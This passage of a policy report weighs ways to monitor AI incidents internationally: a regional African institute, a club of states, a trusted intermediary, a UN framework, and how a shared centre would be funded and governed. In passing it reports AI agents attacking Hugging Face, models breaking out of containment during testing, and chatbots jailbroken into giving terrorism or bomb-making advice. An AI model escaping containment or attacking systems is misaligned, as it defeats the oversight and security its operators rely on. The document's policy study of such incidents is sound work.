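| Global body | Most UN members | A worldwide incident registry | Whatever a treaty grants | $139 million | Money, evidence and consent |

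The costs are only illustrative. The regional figure is the pay of ten specialists on the top British salary, and the intermediary's figure is the pay of twenty such specialists. The club's figure is the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, and the global body's figure is the budget of the commission that monitors nuclear tests.

### A regional institute

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) proposes that the Africa AI Council begin with a temporary working group of existing African specialists. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, launched the Council in 2025. The group would agree on a common African position and speak for the Council abroad. The Council would then set up a permanent task force to check whether models on sale in Africa meet the region's safety standards, and to study local risks for governments.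 As countries built their own units, the task force would become a place for them to compare results.

Proponents' main argument for a regional monitoring team is speed. National AI governance plans often run for 12 to 24 months or longer, and a regional team could start work while those plans were under way. It could also save time by using existing research groups, such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute.

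Kenya is one of the ten members of the international network of testing institutes, so Wiaterek and colleagues overstate when they describe Africa as excluded from it. But Kenya has only a small part in the joint tests, and one country can hardly represent the continent.

The choice of host is a more serious difficulty, because the Council's testers might have to report that a product the Council was promoting was unsafe. Smart Africa's head, Lacina Koné, has said that the Council exists to help Africa use AI to transform its economies, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect it to avoid heavy regulation. The single African institute that Segun and colleagues want would avoid this conflict of interest if it had its own board and budget. It would probably take longer to set up, especially if all 55 members of the African Union had to agree.

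Ten specialists would cost each of Smart Africa's 40 members about $49,000 a year, and less at local salaries. They could test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in the members' languages. Wiaterek and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-4 once gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. Anyone with an account and the help of a Zulu speaker can check the latest models for the same fault. But a regional institute could not get a developer's logs, so it could not have worked out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

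### A club of states without frontier developers

A larger group of states might be able to demand those logs. It could consist of the signatories of the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued this year (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Signing costs nothing, so it is unclear how many signatories would pay for a laboratory.

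The club's leverage would come from access to its members' markets. At a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they may sell. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed it, up from six countries and ten companies two weeks earlier. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted her government to have a "kill switch" that could cut off a model in an emergency. She said this had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a 2024 essay in Noema, had already proposed an international body of national safety authorities that could link market access to compliance with global standards.

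Kill switches would work only for some products. A company can cut off a country's access to a model that runs on the company's servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A hospital that depends on a model would also need a replacement before anyone shut the model off.

More modest conditions would be enough for monitoring. Member states could require companies that sell there to keep their agents' logs, name a contact who is available at any hour, and give the club's investigators the relevant records after a serious incident. Each member would write the conditions into its own law, because the club could not fine anyone. A company might refuse Barbados alone, but refusing thirty countries that include Japan, Germany and India would be harder.

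The United States might retaliate against the club's members, and the smallest would be the easiest to threaten. Anton Leicht expects such retaliation when foreign rules seriously burden American companies. The club would also have no right to test models before release. Britain's institute gets early access to models, but if Britain joined, Washington might object to the institute sharing what it learned. Leaving out the countries with frontier developers makes it easier for the club to agree on priorities, but it also excludes the governments with the best evidence.

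### A trusted intermediary

Companies might give an intermediary information that they would never give a foreign regulator. The case for an intermediary starts from a problem described in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which reports on a closed discussion of AI incidents among 36 experts from 12 countries at the Athens Roundtable in December 2025. Developers know how a model behaves internally, and the businesses that build it into products see what it does to customers. Confidentiality clauses usually stop each side from seeing the other's data. After an accident, neither can tell whether the fault lies in the original model, later changes to it or the way the business used it, and each can plausibly blame the other.

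Participants at the session showed notable support, though not consensus, for ideas including compulsory reporting of severe incidents, voluntary channels for reporting near misses, and shared repositories that international institutions would develop or encourage. An intermediary could run a voluntary channel and supply a shared repository.

Suppose four companies separately discover the same trick for getting bomb-making instructions out of their chatbots. Each sends a confidential report to the intermediary, whose analysts notice the match, replace the companies' names with codes and try the trick on other models. They then send the method to every developer, and a warning that omits it to every member government. A ministry in Accra or Lima would learn of the danger even if it had no power over the companies.

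The Athens participants did not settle whether a disclosure should automatically have regulatory consequences or only add to the evidence. If every report to the intermediary led to an inquiry, companies would stop volunteering them. Complete secrecy would also be wrong, since a company could hide its worst cases with the intermediary and claim to have reported them. It would make sense to keep near misses confidential while preserving every legal duty to report actual harm.

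Most frontier developers are American, so an intermediary based in the United States would be the most convenient for them. But American courts could order it to hand over its files, and the government could press it not to share a warning with other countries. A base in Switzerland or Singapore would reduce these risks, though American export controls might still stop a company from sending technical details abroad. The closest existing plan is SAFE, the exchange that a coalition of technology companies proposed in August, but the companies would run it and governments could only observe.

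### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, hundreds of scientists published an open letter calling for an international body to deal with AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Press reports put their number at anything from 406 to 463, probably because people kept signing. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations:

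1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test these models should immediately adopt very reliable containment. At first they should "air gap" the models by default, which means cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks.
2. Governments and experts should establish an international body to standardise safe ways of giving models more outside access. The body should also have a mandate to "record and track containment failures".
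3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that he and his colleagues wrote the letter because models had broken out of containment during testing (BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The proposed registry would give researchers a common record of such cases, including the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models. It would not cover Grok's sexualised images or chatbots that encourage self-harm, because no model broke out of containment in those cases.

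The letter says laboratories "must" report but, as the Arabic news site Arab48 notes, gives the body no legal power over them, so some government would have to make reporting compulsory. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which has no formal means of enforcement. The letter also sets no deadline for publication, saying only "eventually", so a company could argue for years that publication was premature.

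Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not evidence of an existential danger, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories concede part of this, describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's view does not really count against a registry, because engineers also learn from each other's failures.

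Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, raised a different objection a few days before the letter appeared, saying that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI. That may be true for the EU if the Act's research exemption turns out to be narrow, but Barbados has no such law. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, pointed out that countries can report incidents together without adopting the same rules. A registry is therefore a smaller request than a global regulator, though some headlines conflated the two.

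Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a more ambitious body, an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and release as well as receive incident reports. He discussed the idea with other G7 ministers in September. The United States, a G7 member, opposes burdensome foreign rules on its companies, but under this proposal it would have to accept a board with a say over when they can release a model.

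### What the UN can do now

At the end of the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further than the scientists and asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do this alone. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

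Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the plan beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." He said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get governments to meet the deadline. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

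The UN already has two bodies for AI, which governments approved after a group of UN advisers recommended them (IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*). One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the technology's effects (Gokmen (2026), in *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay*). In June it warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm (UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*), and the day before the Bridgetown summit it published a brief on the value of testing models in a country's own languages. Under the General Assembly resolution that created it, the panel is to summarise existing research once a year without prescribing policy. It cannot demand a company's logs or investigate a break-in.

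The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments that first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion on AI. A two-day meeting cannot handle incidents, and the Dialogue's agreements are not binding. It could still lead many countries to adopt the same incident form, which would help monitoring more than another declaration of principles.

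Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN has the speed or technical capacity to keep up with AI. The UN also lacks partners in many poor countries. According to World Development Report figures that Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so at least three-quarters of them have no team to receive a UN alert.

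### Pledges and payments

In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a global fund to help developing countries with AI, and said this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's yearly revenue (UN News (2026)). That is true only of companies with yearly revenues above $300 billion. The plan goes back to a 2025 report by the United Nations Secretary-General on voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity, which suggested an initial $1–3 billion, mainly from governments and philanthropies (Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*).

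Nobody appears to have pledged or paid anything into the fund. The Bridgetown statement again mentions initial pledges of around $3 billion, but names no donors and makes no firm financial commitment. The UN's smaller Digital Cooperation Fund already pays for joint projects on subjects such as open-source software (Digital Cooperation Fund, *2025 Annual Report*, 2026). A donor who wanted to fund AI monitoring soon could probably start there.

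Even a fully financed global fund of $3 billion might do little for monitoring. The 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", and the fund's first money would help some of the least advanced countries move up a tier within two to four years. The fund could spend everything on the skills, computing power, data and models these countries would need, and employ no incident analysts. Yet $3 billion would run a centre the size of the British institute for 34 years, and setting aside 3% of the fund would pay for the first year.

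Part of the network already exists. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network for AI capacity has 27 centres of excellence in five regions. Participants at Bridgetown also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. A regional institute could use such a pool to test open-weight models without renting machines from a company that makes such models.

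### What thirty members would pay

A club that did not want to wait for donors could charge its members. Suppose it has the British institute's yearly budget of £66 million, about $88 million, and these thirty members:

- Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Australia;
- the UK, France, Germany, Switzerland, Norway and Finland;
- Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Barbados;
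- Israel and the United Arab Emirates;
- Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Ghana, Gambia, Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Cabo Verde.

If everyone pays the same, each owes $2.93 million. The alternative is the UN scale, which the test-ban commission uses. On the UN's rates for 2022–24, these thirty countries together paid 39.324% of the UN's regular budget. To cover the whole cost of the centre, each would pay:

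$88 million × its UN rate ÷ 39.324%

Japan's UN rate was 8.033%, so it would pay $18 million. Kenya's was 0.03%, so it would pay $67,000.

| Member | Equal shares | UN scale |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $2.93 million | $18.0 million |
| Germany | $2.93 million | $13.7 million |
| UK | $2.93 million | $9.8 million |
| India | $2.93 million | $2.3 million |
| Nigeria | $2.93 million | $407,000 |
| Kenya | $2.93 million | $67,000 |
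| Barbados | $2.93 million | $18,000 |
| Gambia, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Cabo Verde | $2.93 million each | $2,200 each |

Gambia would pay about 1,300 times as much under equal shares as under the UN scale, which would in practice keep it out. Under the UN scale, eight members pay more than an equal share and 22 pay less. The newer rates the UN has used since 2025 would change individual bills but not the general pattern.

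The scale also makes the centre depend on a few rich members. Japan, Germany, the UK and France would together pay 58% of the budget. If the United States and China also joined, and no member paid more than the UN's limit of 22%, those two would pay about 44%. Kenya's bill would fall by only about $29,000, a small saving in return for depending on two rivals for nearly half of the budget. However, a body that included both could get evidence that the club could not.

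### Who controls the centre

Raw reports should go only to the office that received them and to a few vetted analysts at the shared centre. If every member could read every report, the Kenyan police could read a Kenyan activist's complaint about a face recognition system they use. Other members would get the common fields and the findings. Investigators could see a company's logs for one case at a time, and the centre would record each time anyone opened them. A committee of members could audit those records, since the host country's intelligence services would have an interest in the files. The centre could share answers to its own harmless test questions with everybody.

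**Setting priorities.** If votes were proportional to payments, the four largest funders could outvote the other 26 members. If every member had one vote, the 16 that pay least would have a majority while providing 6.5% of the money, and the large funders might lose interest. One solution is to require that the budget win both a majority of members and a majority weighted by payments. The centre could then reserve a fifth of its budget and divide it equally among members, with each choosing the work its share funds. Kenya would direct about $590,000 of work a year, nearly nine times its dues. It could spend this on testing chatbots in Kiswahili, even if every richer member preferred more testing of AI hacking skills.

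If Japan withdrew, the centre would lose a fifth of its income, and the other members would have to pay 26% more to replace it. The test-ban commission takes away a state's vote when it fails to pay, but doing the same to a departing member would not replace the lost money. The centre could build a reserve as large as Japan's yearly payment by saving $3.6 million a year, about 4% of its budget, for five years. If members also had to give a year's notice before leaving, the centre would have two years to find new money or cut its work in an orderly way.

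A government that hosts the centre can refuse visas, seize computers or pressure the staff. The host agreement should protect the staff and files from the local courts and police, as such agreements normally do for international organisations. But a government can break an agreement, so the centre also needs an encrypted copy of its records in a second member state and software that others can run. The centre could also lose access to models even if its host is not hostile, as the British institute lost early access to new models in September. A second site would not restore that access.

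If the centre hired a hundred specialists in equal numbers from thirty members, it would take about three from each. Britain would lose only a small share of its specialists, but a country with three would have none left to use the centre's findings. The centre could instead borrow people for two years, pay for their replacements while they were away, and guarantee that they could return to their old jobs. It could also put some posts in existing centres in Nairobi or Accra, so that people could join without emigrating. Some would still leave for better jobs afterwards, so the centre should also pay to train more people than it borrows.

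### Build now or wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that governments may not coordinate seriously until a crisis makes the harm from inaction too great to ignore. In their view, the United States sees no reason to limit its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept checks that would let outsiders see confidential model weights and training processes. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology, so they are also reluctant to accept strict rules. Wilkinson and colleagues do not think more summits or better principles will change these interests.

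A crisis might lead states to create a shared monitoring body. The Chernobyl disaster led states to agree on international norms for nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new rules for banks. The WannaCry attacks of 2017, which locked computers around the world, led governments to strengthen their cyber authorities. Wilkinson and colleagues note that experts had long understood the risks behind Chernobyl and the financial crisis, but only a visible failure broke the political resistance. They also treat the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning, and acknowledge that crises often lead to governance that isn't good.

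The break-ins of summer 2026 partly tested this argument, which Chatham House had published in March. They were alarming and public, but did far less damage than Chernobyl. Within five months they had helped prompt the scientists' letter, and the US–China incident channel, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit had followed, though these also had other causes. None of these can compel a company to do anything, which fits the view that binding global rules need a bigger shock. But governments did take small steps without a catastrophe, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas. The test-ban network shows how far such steps can go, since its members have built nearly all of it even though the treaty has never taken effect.

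Their argument is also a good reason to start building the centre now. In the cases they studied, governments responded best when they could use existing institutions, specialists and monitoring. They recommend drafting treaty texts in advance, agreeing on which AI risks are unacceptable, and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. A centre that opened the week after a disaster would have no earlier records to show whether 15 reports of the same fault were unusual. It would also be hiring at the same time as everyone else, and the EU's AI Office was slow to fill senior posts even without a crisis.

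Starting early has risks too. Several regional bodies might each choose their own form, which a global registry would later have to reconcile. Using a common form from the first day would avoid most of this problem. Governments might also use a weak body as an excuse to do nothing more, pointing to its registry even if the most important companies ignored it. To counter this, the centre could publish a yearly list of the incidents it had asked to investigate and the companies that had refused.

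The club could begin with $8.8 million a year, a tenth of the British institute's budget. If members split this in proportion to their UN dues, Japan would pay $1.8 million a year and Kenya $6,700. The budget would cover 25 specialists on the top British salary and the daily chatbot tests in 30 languages, with about $3 million left for premises, training and investigations. If a crisis later persuaded the United States and China to join, the centre could already have staff, records and several years of practice.
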